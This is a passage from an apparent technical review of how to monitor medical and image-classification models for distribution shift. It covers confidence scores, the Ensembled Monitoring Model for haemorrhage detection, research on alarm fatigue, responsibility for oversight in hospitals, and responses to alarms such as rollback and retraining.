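The score is the largest of these probabilities. T is the temperature, normally 1. With logits of 4, 1 and 0, the score is 94% at T = 1 and 74% at T = 2. Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence or underconfidence by fitting T to a set of labelled source cases. The predicted label stays the same because dividing the logits by T does not change which one is largest.

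Temperature scaling works well on familiar data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of ConvNeXt, an image classifier, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ordinary web photographs. On the most severely corrupted images, however, it raised the ECE of another classifier, EVA, by 0.034.

Both classifiers belong to a generation of models that is underconfident on familiar web images. Shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so moderate shifts brought the two closer together. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, which probably explains why it made calibration worse under severe shift. The underconfidence may be specific to web images. After Hekler and colleagues retrained four types of network on skin lesion images, calibration in all four got worse as image corruption increased, as it had in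 older models.

The most recent measurements are worse. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, with a small classifier on top. They added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to satellite and aerial images:

- On clean images, the average accuracy was 84% and the ECE about 0.04.
- With cloud at level 3 of 5, accuracy fell to 34%, and the ECE exceeded 0.2 for every encoder but one.
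- At level 5, accuracy was 15% and the ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82.

Almost all the models became overconfident. Temperature scaling could not counteract this, because the temperature was fitted on 400 clean images, as it would be in practice if nobody had foreseen the shift. Testing on clean images didn't help to choose an encoder either, because the encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images had a correlation of only 0.07 with their ranking under level 3 cloud.

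Simulated cloud is a harsh test, and more improvement is possible under milder shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as new scanners, hospitals and patient populations. They added unrelated photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the source images, to the calibration data. This improved calibration under shift but often worsened it on source data. Presumably the texture images lower all confidence scores, which helps when the model is overconfident but otherwise makes calibration worse.

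Softmax scores are a poor test of whether an input is unusual. Li and colleagues set thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. At those thresholds, scores based on the logits also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images, averaged over 14 networks. *CORE* (2026) likewise says that these methods cannot detect an unfamiliar image that produces confident logits.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, and its score is usually the average of their probabilities. If three models assign probabilities of 95%, 60% and 40% to a label, the ensemble's score is 65%. The models may disagree on an unfamiliar case even if each is confident, as in Detectron and D3M.

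Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models on both source and shifted data. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results. Calibrating each model before averaging worked better under shift than calibrating the average. Adding texture images, which helped single models, often made ensembles worse.

Lehmann and colleagues, by contrast, found that ensembles could not counteract the corruptions in their study. Their ensembles consisted of five small classifiers that shared an encoder, while Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained networks. If cloud removes the relevant information before it reaches the five classifiers, they are unlikely to disagree. The severity of the corruptions may also explain part of the difference in results.

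Li and colleagues raise the more basic objection that, with more source data, the models in an ensemble converge on the same rule and so disagree less about all inputs, including those unlike any in the source data. In one experiment, a related method that represents uncertainty about the last layer's weights got worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training data grew.

### Distance from the source data

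A distance score measures how far a case is from the source data. A common version uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the source cases vary in each direction:

1. The developer runs source cases through the network and records h, the list of numbers in the last layer before the logits.
2. For each label c, the developer computes the average μ_c, along with a shared covariance matrix Σ that describes the spread.
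3. For a new case, the software computes (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) for every label and keeps the smallest value.
4. It flags the case if that value exceeds a threshold, for example one that 95% of source cases stay below.

For a single number instead of a list, this distance is the square of the number of standard deviations from the nearest average. Park and colleagues found that this distance and a related method could exclude most unsuitable inputs to three health models, with a detection accuracy above 95% in most cases.

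Distance methods work less well when unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because the network's training had not required it to tell dogs from cats. Distance methods also depend heavily on the type of network. In *CORE*'s benchmarks, their performance differed more between convolutional networks and transformers than any other kind of method's did.

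Under distribution shift, a distance score may rise even when the change is harmless, or rise too little when it is harmful. Lehmann and colleagues found that the internal representations of encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images changed less under corruption than those of encoders trained on ordinary photographs, yet lost as much of the information needed for the task. A distance computed from such representations could therefore understate the problem.

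### Conformal prediction sets

A conformal prediction set replaces the score with a list of labels, and is designed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A simple version works as follows:

1. The developer takes n labelled source cases that the model did not train on, and computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high value means that the correct label surprised the model.
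2. The developer sorts these values and finds the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, this is the 90th smallest. Call it q.
3. For a new case, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. A brain scan with a 97% probability of haemorrhage gets only the label "haemorrhage". A scan with a 70% probability gets both "haemorrhage" and "no haemorrhage", so the user can see that the prediction is uncertain.

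The method guarantees the 90% rate even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as the new case and the labelled cases are exchangeable. But the rate is an average over all cases. If 80% of scans are easy and their sets are right 97.5% of the time, the guarantee still holds when the sets for the other 20% are right only 60% of the time.

Distribution shift removes the guarantee, but the actual rate can rise or fall. It rose in Prinster and colleagues' medical spending data and fell in Podkopaev and Ramdas's experiment with thick fog. Set size is a warning only if the model's probabilities become less certain, because an overconfident model keeps producing small sets that leave out the right label. Reweighting the labelled cases can restore the guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are correct.

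None of the four kinds of score can detect concept shift, because each depends only on the input once the developer has fixed the models, temperature and thresholds. Label-free monitoring can miss concept shift for the same reason.

### Abstention

Abstention means withholding outputs that have low scores. The share of cases that the model still answers is its coverage, and lower coverage usually means fewer errors among the answers. The model in the first table offers these choices:

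| Lowest score answered | Coverage | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 22% |
| 70% | 80% | 19% |
| 90% | 50% | 12% |

For a given coverage, the error rate depends only on how well the scores rank the outputs. Calibration matters when someone chooses a threshold by reading the scores as probabilities, for instance by assuming that answers scored above 90% will be wrong less than 10% of the time.

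Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, studied a Siemens prototype that looks for brain haemorrhages on CT scans and gives each result a confidence between 50% and 100%. They counted every scan with confidence below a threshold as positive so that a person would check it, which makes sense when a missed haemorrhage is worse than an unnecessary check. A threshold of 60% significantly improved the AUC, but they chose it after comparing ten thresholds on past scans from one hospital, so it may work less well elsewhere.

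Distribution shift can undermine abstention because wrong outputs with high confidence pass the threshold. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that confidence-based abstention could not avoid such errors in their experiments. Abstention is also of limited use when accuracy is very low. Even if confidence scores ranked every correct output above every wrong one, a model with 15% accuracy would have to withhold about 83% of its outputs to bring the error rate among the rest down to 10%.

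### Deferral to a person

Deferral sends a withheld case to a person, and is worthwhile only if the person is likely to do better. If m(x) is the model's expected loss on case x, h(x) the person's expected loss and c the cost of the person's time, the rule is to defer when

m(x) > h(x) + c.

Suppose a detector reports no haemorrhage on a scan that has an 8% chance of showing one. If a missed haemorrhage counts as a loss of 10 units, accepting the report has an expected loss of 0.8. Deferring to a radiologist takes time, which counts as a loss of 0.3. If radiologists miss a quarter of such haemorrhages, their expected loss from errors is 0.08 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.2 (ignoring false positives), so the total is 0.5 and deferral is better. If the bleeding is so faint that they would miss 70%, the total is 0.86 and deferral is worse, even though the model is just as likely to be wrong.

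Abstention with a fixed threshold is the special case in which h(x) is the same for every case. This assumption is convenient but often untrue, because cases that are hard for a model may also be hard for people. A person's error rate on deferred cases can therefore be higher than their average. If the model is overconfident after a distribution shift, its estimate of m(x) is too low, and the system defers too rarely just when the model has become less reliable. Even when the estimates are good, people may ignore or misread the scores they see.

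### The Ensembled Monitoring Model

Most of these scores require access to the model's internal numbers, which are often unavailable in commercial products. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only the product's final answer. The Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), built at Stanford, checks a detector that reports whether a head CT scan shows a haemorrhage. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the detector for use.

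EMM consists of five neural networks with different architectures, which Fang and colleagues trained on 18,370 CT studies from a public competition. Each network examines the scan and answers yes or no. The share of networks that agree with the detector indicates how far to trust the detector's output. This share is not a calibrated score, so 80% agreement does not mean an 80% chance that the output is right.

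They tested EMM on 2,919 studies from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a haemorrhage:

| Detector's output | All five networks agreed | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Wrong | 138 | 454 |

The detector made 592 errors, an error rate of 20%. The rate was 9% when all five networks agreed with it and 35% when at least one disagreed, so agreement is informative. But all five networks agreed with the detector on 138 of its errors (23%), and in those cases EMM would have strengthened a radiologist's confidence in a wrong answer.

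The published counts imply that 117 of the 138 were missed haemorrhages and 21 were false positives. These errors mostly involved very faint bleeding or features that closely resembled it. Overall, the detector missed 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages, or 40%. If each of the five networks also missed 40%, independently of the others, all five would have missed only five or six of those 532, but they all missed 117. Separate training therefore did not make the errors independent, probably because the same scans are hard for all the networks. The detector's vendor may also have trained it on the same public data, which Fang and colleagues could not check.

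### Gains and false alarms at different prevalences

Carey reports in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* that EMM sorts outputs into increased, similar and decreased confidence, which physicians see as green, yellow and red. If the detector reports a haemorrhage, agreement of 40% or less puts the output in the decreased group. If it reports none, the output goes in that group only when all five networks disagree with the detector. Fang and colleagues based these thresholds on radiologists' advice and the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement.

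They then resampled the studies to imitate populations in which haemorrhages are less common. The gain in the table is how much the accuracy of the detector's outputs would rise, in relative terms, if radiologists corrected every error in the decreased group. A false alarm is a correct output in that group.

| Share of scans with a haemorrhage | Detector reports haemorrhage: gain | False alarms | Detector reports none: gain | False alarms |
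|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

When haemorrhages are rare, a larger share of the detector's positive reports are false, so there is more to correct. The counts imply that at 5% prevalence about 46% of positive reports would be right, and a relative gain of 38% would raise this to about 63%. Negative reports have less room for improvement at low prevalence, because almost all of them are already right.

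Fang and colleagues conclude that, for negative reports, EMM has a net benefit only at 30% prevalence. At 5%, it would find about four missed haemorrhages per 1,000 scans and prompt about 14 unnecessary reviews. Their comparison weights these equally, but if missing a haemorrhage is ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, EMM is worthwhile at 5% too. The larger problem is that the detector would miss about 20 haemorrhages per 1,000 scans at this prevalence, and EMM would leave about 16 of them unflagged.

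These benefits are simulated. The calculation assumes that radiologists always get flagged cases right, and no radiologist in the study used EMM to read scans. Radiologists do make mistakes. In Tombach and colleagues' study, the original reports missed 15 of 314 known haemorrhages. Radiologists also normally read the scans themselves and would catch some of the detector's errors without EMM. A trial would need to compare radiologists who have both the detector and EMM with radiologists who have only the detector.

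EMM can suffer from distribution shift. About 41% of its training scans showed a haemorrhage. At 5% prevalence, small networks trained on 918 studies caught the detector's errors better than large ones trained on all 18,370. Fang and colleagues suggest that the large networks had adapted too closely to the training prevalence. Otherwise, more data generally helped up to about 10,000 studies, and four or five networks were a good starting point.

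*npj Digital Medicine* published the study on 16 October 2025. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* expresses hope that others will adapt EMM to other diagnostic tasks. The May 2026 policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, by Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, adds that performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because the training data underrepresented some groups or differed from the test data. Neither document mentions a trial with radiologists or a hospital that uses EMM in routine care.

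## Presenting alarms to the people who run the system

Even an accurate monitor can send operators mostly false alarms, because harmful shifts are rare. Operators may then respond slowly, ignore alarms or waste time checking a model that is working well. Most research on these reactions concerns alarms about aircraft, machines and patients, but operators who monitor models face the same basic problem.

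### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a harmful shift occurs in 1 week out of 100. A monitor tests the data once a week, detects 90% of harmful shifts and has a false alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 weeks, there are 10 harmful shifts, and the monitor detects 9 of them. It also raises false alarms in about 50 of the other 990 weeks. If p is the share of weeks with a harmful shift, s the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, then

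P(harmful shift | alarm) = sp / [sp + a(1 − p)] = 0.009 / 0.0585 = 15%.

Detecting every harmful shift would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.9% would raise it to about half, if the detection rate stayed the same. If harmful shifts occurred in 1 week out of 10, two-thirds of the original monitor's alarms would be real. Sequential tests can limit how often false alarms occur, but the share of alarms that are real still depends on how common harmful shifts are.

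In this example, a week without an alarm is much more informative than a week with one. The monitor raises no alarm in about 940 of the 1,000 weeks, and only one of those has a harmful shift.

Testing many features or subgroups produces more false alarms and lowers the share of alarms that are real. If the operator tests 20 independent subgroups at the same 5% rate and each harmful shift affects one of them, the operator will get about 1,000 false alarms and 9 real ones over 1,000 weeks. A Bonferroni correction reduces the false alarms to about 50. But for a one-sided test with a normally distributed statistic, it also lowers the detection rate from 90% to 55%, so only about 10% of alarms are real.

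Watching only the overall average isn't a good alternative because, as Leest and colleagues point out, failures often affect small parts of the data and don't show up in overall metrics. If the error rate rises from 8% to 28% in a group that makes up 5% of cases, the overall rate rises by only 1 percentage point.

False alarms are also common in other fields. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of US controllers' conflict alerts for high-altitude traffic were nuisances, as were 91% of low-altitude warnings. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* describes a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts to be false. Misaligned position data contributed to these, so rarity is not always the only cause of false alarms.

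### How people respond to false alarms and misses

Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to an alarm system, known as compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to take no action while there is no alert. "Acting on alarms" and "trusting silence" are clearer names here, because "reliance" also means acting on a model's output.

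In principle, false alarms should make people less willing to act on alarms, and missed events should make them less willing to assume that all is well when no alarm sounds. A false alarm by itself gives no reason to doubt the system when it is silent.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and to press a button when the gauge left its safe range. There were 80 trials of 30 seconds, and half included a failure. One group had no help, while the others had an aid that gave spoken alerts. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect. In the table, the detection score (d′) measures how well students told failures from normal readings, and higher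 is better.

| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Response time after a true alarm | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Misses did not make students slower to act on alarms, but students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to act as those with the perfect aid. The false-alarm group still responded to 93% of true alarms, apparently after checking the gauge. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms and detected failures less well than students with no aid.

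False alarms also made students trust the aid less when it was silent. In trials with no failure and no alarm, students whose aid was prone to false alarms tracked the target worse than those with the perfect aid. They were probably checking the gauge, although their aid never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more readily than misses, and may conclude that the whole system is unreliable. The sound of the extra alarms could also have distracted the students.

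These effects may be larger or smaller in model monitoring. Each group had only eight students before the researchers excluded one for very poor tracking. More than half of the alarms from the aid prone to false alarms were real, compared with 15% in the weekly example. The students also found out after every trial whether they had responded correctly, whereas an operator may not find out for months.

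### Evidence for and against the cry wolf effect

The "cry wolf" effect is the tendency to respond more slowly or less often to alarms after many false ones. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) found the effect in student pilots, but also found that more false alarms could improve overall performance. The pilots did a task similar to flying while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. A basic version of the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses in 80 events in one experiment, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses in another. With more false alarms and fewer misses, pilots were less ready to act on alerts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did the flying task better.

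This result is compatible with the students' poor performance in the earlier experiment. The pilots' alert system produced a moderate number of false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, and 72% of its alerts were still real. The best setting therefore depends on how harmful a miss would be and how many false alarms people already receive.

Frequent false alerts may not make experienced air traffic controllers respond less reliably to true ones. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar records around 497 alerts at five US facilities, 47% of which were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missing or late responses to true ones. Five facilities is a small sample for this comparison, and controllers often acted before the alert because they were already watching the aircraft. An operator of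 an AI system who is still waiting for labels has no comparable way to see the model's errors.

Hospital staff face far more alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded 2,558,760 alarms from 77 intensive care beds in 31 days. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. Trained nurses checked 12,671 heart rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% to be false. The paper also describes a death, publicised in 2010, that followed several low heart rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

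Newer studies find both harm and benefit from alarms. Of the 48 studies of alerts in a 2026 review, *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 found negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found that staff in three Swedish emergency departments took slightly longer to confirm alarms during busier periods. An extra 128 alarms per hour were associated with a one-second longer delay for high-severity alarms. For low-severity alarms, about five extra per hour were associated with the same increase.

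### Override rates and alert fatigue

Doctors override most warnings about drug interactions. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and calculated an average override rate of 79.8% (range 55.4% to 95.7%). The share of overrides that reviewers considered inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the studies assessed what happened to patients.

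A doctor who overrides an alert may still have heeded the warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. But the two most common reasons, which together accounted for 60% of overrides, were that the doctor would monitor the patient or adjust the dose "as recommended".

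Clinicians are also much more likely to accept an alert that is relevant to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. The counts imply that they accepted 96% of alerts for patients with no record of taking such a drug before, and 40% for patients who had a record. Many probably reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug was at less risk.

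These results make the override rate a poor measure of fatigue. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined alert fatigue in measurable terms. They recommend looking for a large, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. They also warn against assuming that fatigue causes overrides. If staff override alerts because they underestimate a particular danger, making alerts more selective could cause misses without solving the problem, while stating the danger more clearly might help.

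Complaints aren't a reliable measure either. Some staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that useless alerts caused them little fatigue because they had stopped depending on the alerts.

Whether people accept alerts seems to depend more on how many they get and how often the alerts repeat than on how much other work they have. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians who received about 1.27 million reminders to give recommended care. With each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood of accepting one fell by 30%. It also fell by 10% for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits made no clear difference.

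The study by Ancker and colleagues was not an experiment, and clinicians who received more reminders may also have had more complicated patients. The researchers found no gradual decline in responses to six new reminders, although they cite another study in which responses to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. For operators of models, the findings suggest combining repeated alarms about the same fault into one.

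### Graded alarms

A graded alarm has more than one level, so people can respond quickly to strong evidence and more cautiously to weak evidence. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students placed orders while a monitor checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. They had five seconds to decide whether to repair a container and could not inspect it themselves. Each version of the monitor was equally sensitive and gave 68 alerts, and the students knew how often each kind of alert was right.

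| Version | Alerts (share real) | Alerts acted on | Faulty containers repaired | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 68 (43%) | 38 | about 16 | about 22 |
| Two levels | 16 (88%), 52 (29%) | 16, 12 | about 18 | about 10 |
| Three levels | 16 (88%), 18 (50%), 34 (18%) | 16, 12, 1 | about 20 | about 9 |

The last two columns are estimates from the average number of responses and the share of alerts that were real. Grading the alerts significantly reduced needless repairs but not misses. Wiczorek and colleagues acknowledge that a single alarm with a higher threshold might have worked as well, because students with three levels ignored nearly all the weakest warnings.

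By contrast, the student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments did no better overall with a graded alert. One likely reason is that its top level was right only slightly more often than the single-level alert. In the first experiment, the top level was right 81% of the time and the single-level alert 78%. In the chemical plant, the figures were 88% and 43%.

A graded version of the weekly monitor could reserve urgent alarms for evidence strong enough to keep the false alarm rate at 0.1%. If the statistic is normally distributed, as before, 1,000 weeks would produce about five urgent alarms, four of them real, and about 53 weaker warnings, 9% of them real. But nearly half of the harmful shifts would produce only a warning, so someone would still have to review the warnings regularly.

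### What to include in an alarm

Suppose a hospital's monitor sends the message "Age distribution changed, p < 0.001". An operator could do more with a message that the error rate has risen from 8% to an estimated 15% (likely range 11% to 19%), when the largest tolerated rise is 5 percentage points. The message could add that most of the extra errors involve patients over 80. A graph of the past few months could show whether the rise was sudden and whether it followed a software update.

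The main argument for showing expected harm is that the size of a statistical change poorly predicts the loss of accuracy. Hospital alarms show that a real event may not require action. Drew and colleagues found that 93% of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, were for episodes too short to need treatment. None of the alarm studies described here compared drift alarms with and without an estimate of harm, so the benefit for operators remains an inference.

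Naming the affected feature or subgroup in an alarm shows the operator where to start looking. One alarm can list all the affected subgroups instead of sending a message for each. A doctor in the hospital interviews similarly wanted a single alert once all of a patient's blood tests were back. The evidence that naming the feature or subgroup helps locate faults comes mainly from practitioners' experience. Leest and colleagues describe engineers who write rules from their own judgement, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. These engineers record their reasons only in chat messages or private notes. If the alarm included the reason for its rule, a colleague could judge whether the rule still applied.

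The case for showing uncertainty also rests largely on expert opinion. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said that measuring and recording the uncertainty of monitoring was extremely important, and that people ignored it. An uncertainty range can help an operator distinguish a small sample with a few extra errors from strong evidence of a failure, but only if the operator understands the range.

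The evidence is better for letting people check the data behind an alarm. In an experiment in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that access to the data improved students' responses to both single-level and graded alarms. Checking the data interfered with the students' other task only with single-level alarms. Students performed best when they had both graded alarms and access to the data.

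It can also help operators to see how often earlier alarms of the same kind were real. In the intensive care data, the accuracy of six kinds of heart rhythm alarm ranged from 3.3% to 68.7%, according to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*. A note that "2 of the last 40 alarms of this kind were real" would help an operator set priorities, if someone had investigated those alarms and recorded the results.

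### Urgent alarms, periodic reports and dashboards

An alarm that interrupts someone is worthwhile only if a prompt response would prevent harm. A sudden doubling of the error rate may justify an interruption, while a slow change in patients' ages can usually wait for a weekly report. Staff in the Swedish emergency departments confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity alarms in a median of 132 seconds. Timing also matters, because doctors in the hospital interviews quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they had opened a patient's record for another purpose.

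How often to send periodic reports is less clear, and Rao and colleagues list monitoring frequency as an open question. A sensible interval depends on how quickly the model can cause harm and how soon labels arrive. Reports also need to reach someone with the time and authority to act on them.

A monitoring dashboard is a screen that shows many metrics together, often as graphs over time. It is useful for regular reviews and for investigating alarms, but it can't warn an operator who isn't looking at it. The dashboard could show overall performance first, and subgroups and individual features on request. This layout keeps dozens of minor changes from hiding an important one, but it is a design judgement that none of the experiments above tested.

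The interviews by Shankar and colleagues and the focus groups with practitioners described earlier identified problems with existing monitoring tools, such as false alarms and scattered information, but these studies didn't compare dashboards or measure whether a display leads to faster or better decisions. Naveed and colleagues found that the literature often overlooks practitioners' difficulties and that few monitoring tools can be adapted to their needs.

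## Who is responsible for monitoring and what follows an alarm

An alarm helps only if someone has the job of receiving it and the authority to act on it. In health care, the best-documented field, it is often unclear who has that job.

### The responsibility vacuum

For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 people who work on medical AI: ten clinical informaticists (specialists in hospital data and software), five experts in law or ethics, three computer scientists and three clinicians. Nearly all discussed models that lose accuracy or treat some groups badly. But the researchers found no well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining models, even at large academic hospitals that build their own.

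Most monitoring was occasional and informal. A chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody was monitoring anything, so the hospital began by checking models at least once a year. A computer scientist described a laboratory system, not an AI model, that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. Many hospital models take laboratory results as inputs.

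The participants gave several reasons why monitoring goes undone:

- No profession regards it as its own job. One computer scientist thought that it was not the role of machine learning researchers and that hospital IT departments were too overwhelmed by old software. A legal expert compared relying on physicians to sending a whole soccer team off the field except the goalkeeper.
- Failures are hard to see. A nurse may notice that a tool works badly for a patient from a small group, and another nurse may notice the same thing months later, but nobody connects the two cases. It is also hard to prove that a wrong output harmed a patient who was already ill.
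- People who know the models leave. Academic hospitals train junior engineers, who then find better-paid work elsewhere.
- Hospitals fear being left behind, so they give new tools priority over the upkeep of old ones.

Owens and colleagues also suggest that a hospital may benefit from "strategic ignorance", or not looking for failures, because the law doesn't always hold institutions liable for harms they didn't know about. The interviews support this less directly. Participants described colleagues who knew about bias and drift and went ahead anyway, which suggests that monitoring had a low priority, but not necessarily that anyone was avoiding evidence. The sample was small, and the researchers found participants partly through personal contacts and referrals. All the participants did some academic research, so the interviews may not represent smaller community hospitals.

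### How often anyone plans to monitor

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined 692 devices approved from 1995 to 2023. Only 9.0% of the approvals, or about 62, contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. Dolin and colleagues cite this figure as the share of tools with a surveillance plan, but a manufacturer can monitor a device without a prospective study, or have a plan that the approval documents omit. The figure may therefore understate how many manufacturers monitor their devices.

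A newer analysis, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covers devices cleared through 5 December 2025. It linked only 34 of them (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. These trials test whether a device works, so the result doesn't update the 9% figure. It does mean operators often lack good evidence of a device's initial performance, which makes a later decline harder to recognise.

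Hospitals don't reliably check the AI they use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess the accuracy of their AI and 51.4% had no procedure for assessing bias.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments but does not identify the review. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight vanishes once the software goes live, but the evidence does not establish this, because a paper about building a model may not describe what the hospital did afterwards.

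### Responses to an alarm

An operator who receives an alarm can investigate, restrict the model's use, roll it back to an earlier version, recalibrate it or retrain it. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) proposes numerical triggers for some of these responses. A population stability index (PSI) above 0.1 would prompt an investigation, and one above 0.2 would prompt retraining. A fall in AUC of more than 5% or a rise in the Brier score of more than 15% would require a review. The paper also proposes color-coded alerts, with yellow for investigation, orange for recalibration and red for rollback.

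Such rules make the next step clear, and Al-Horani and Tadesse advise hospitals to adapt the thresholds to their own patients. But the retraining rule is doubtful, because a high PSI may reflect a harmless change or a broken table, and retraining is the wrong response to either.

Each response to an alarm can also do harm. The model usually keeps running during an investigation. If it handles 100 cases a day and its error rate has risen from 8% to 20%, each day of investigation adds 12 errors.

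Restricting use means switching the model off for some patients or sites, or altogether, as the University of Michigan's hospital did with its sepsis alerts in 2020. This prevents those errors, but staff also lose the model's correct outputs and may have stopped looking for the cases it used to catch. An operator that checks many groups may also restrict one that looks bad only by chance.

Rolling back works well if an update caused the failure. If the patients or scanners have changed, the old version will run on the same changed data and may do worse than the new one.

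Recalibration usually needs fewer labels than retraining, but most recalibration methods don't change how the model ranks patients by risk. These methods therefore can't fix a model that no longer distinguishes patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't.

Retraining can improve the ranking, but the model may learn from faulty records or a temporary event. Al-Horani and Tadesse warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier knowledge as it adapts to new data. For example, an imaging model might forget the patterns of rare tumours, and the overall error rate would barely rise because there are so few such cases.

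Retraining a model on outcomes it has influenced is especially risky. In the earlier readmission example, 40 of 100 flagged patients would return to hospital without a follow-up appointment, and 20 would return with one. A model retrained on the records of patients who got appointments, with no information about the appointments, estimates that such patients have a 20% risk. If the hospital flags only patients with a risk above 30%, it stops flagging them and giving them appointments, and 40 return. The next retraining raises their estimated risk to 40%, and the cycle can start again.

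Feedback can also reinforce a model's errors. If doctors test mainly the patients the model flags, they will find the disease mainly among those patients, and retraining will strengthen whatever pattern the model began with. As with monitoring such outcomes, the remedies are complete records of treatments and tests, or some random assignment where ethical.

### AEGIS

Few hospitals have explicit rules for choosing among these responses. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) offers a set. Each time new data arrive, its software retrains the model and applies two sets of rules. One determines whether the new version may replace the current one, and the other determines whether the current one is still safe to use.

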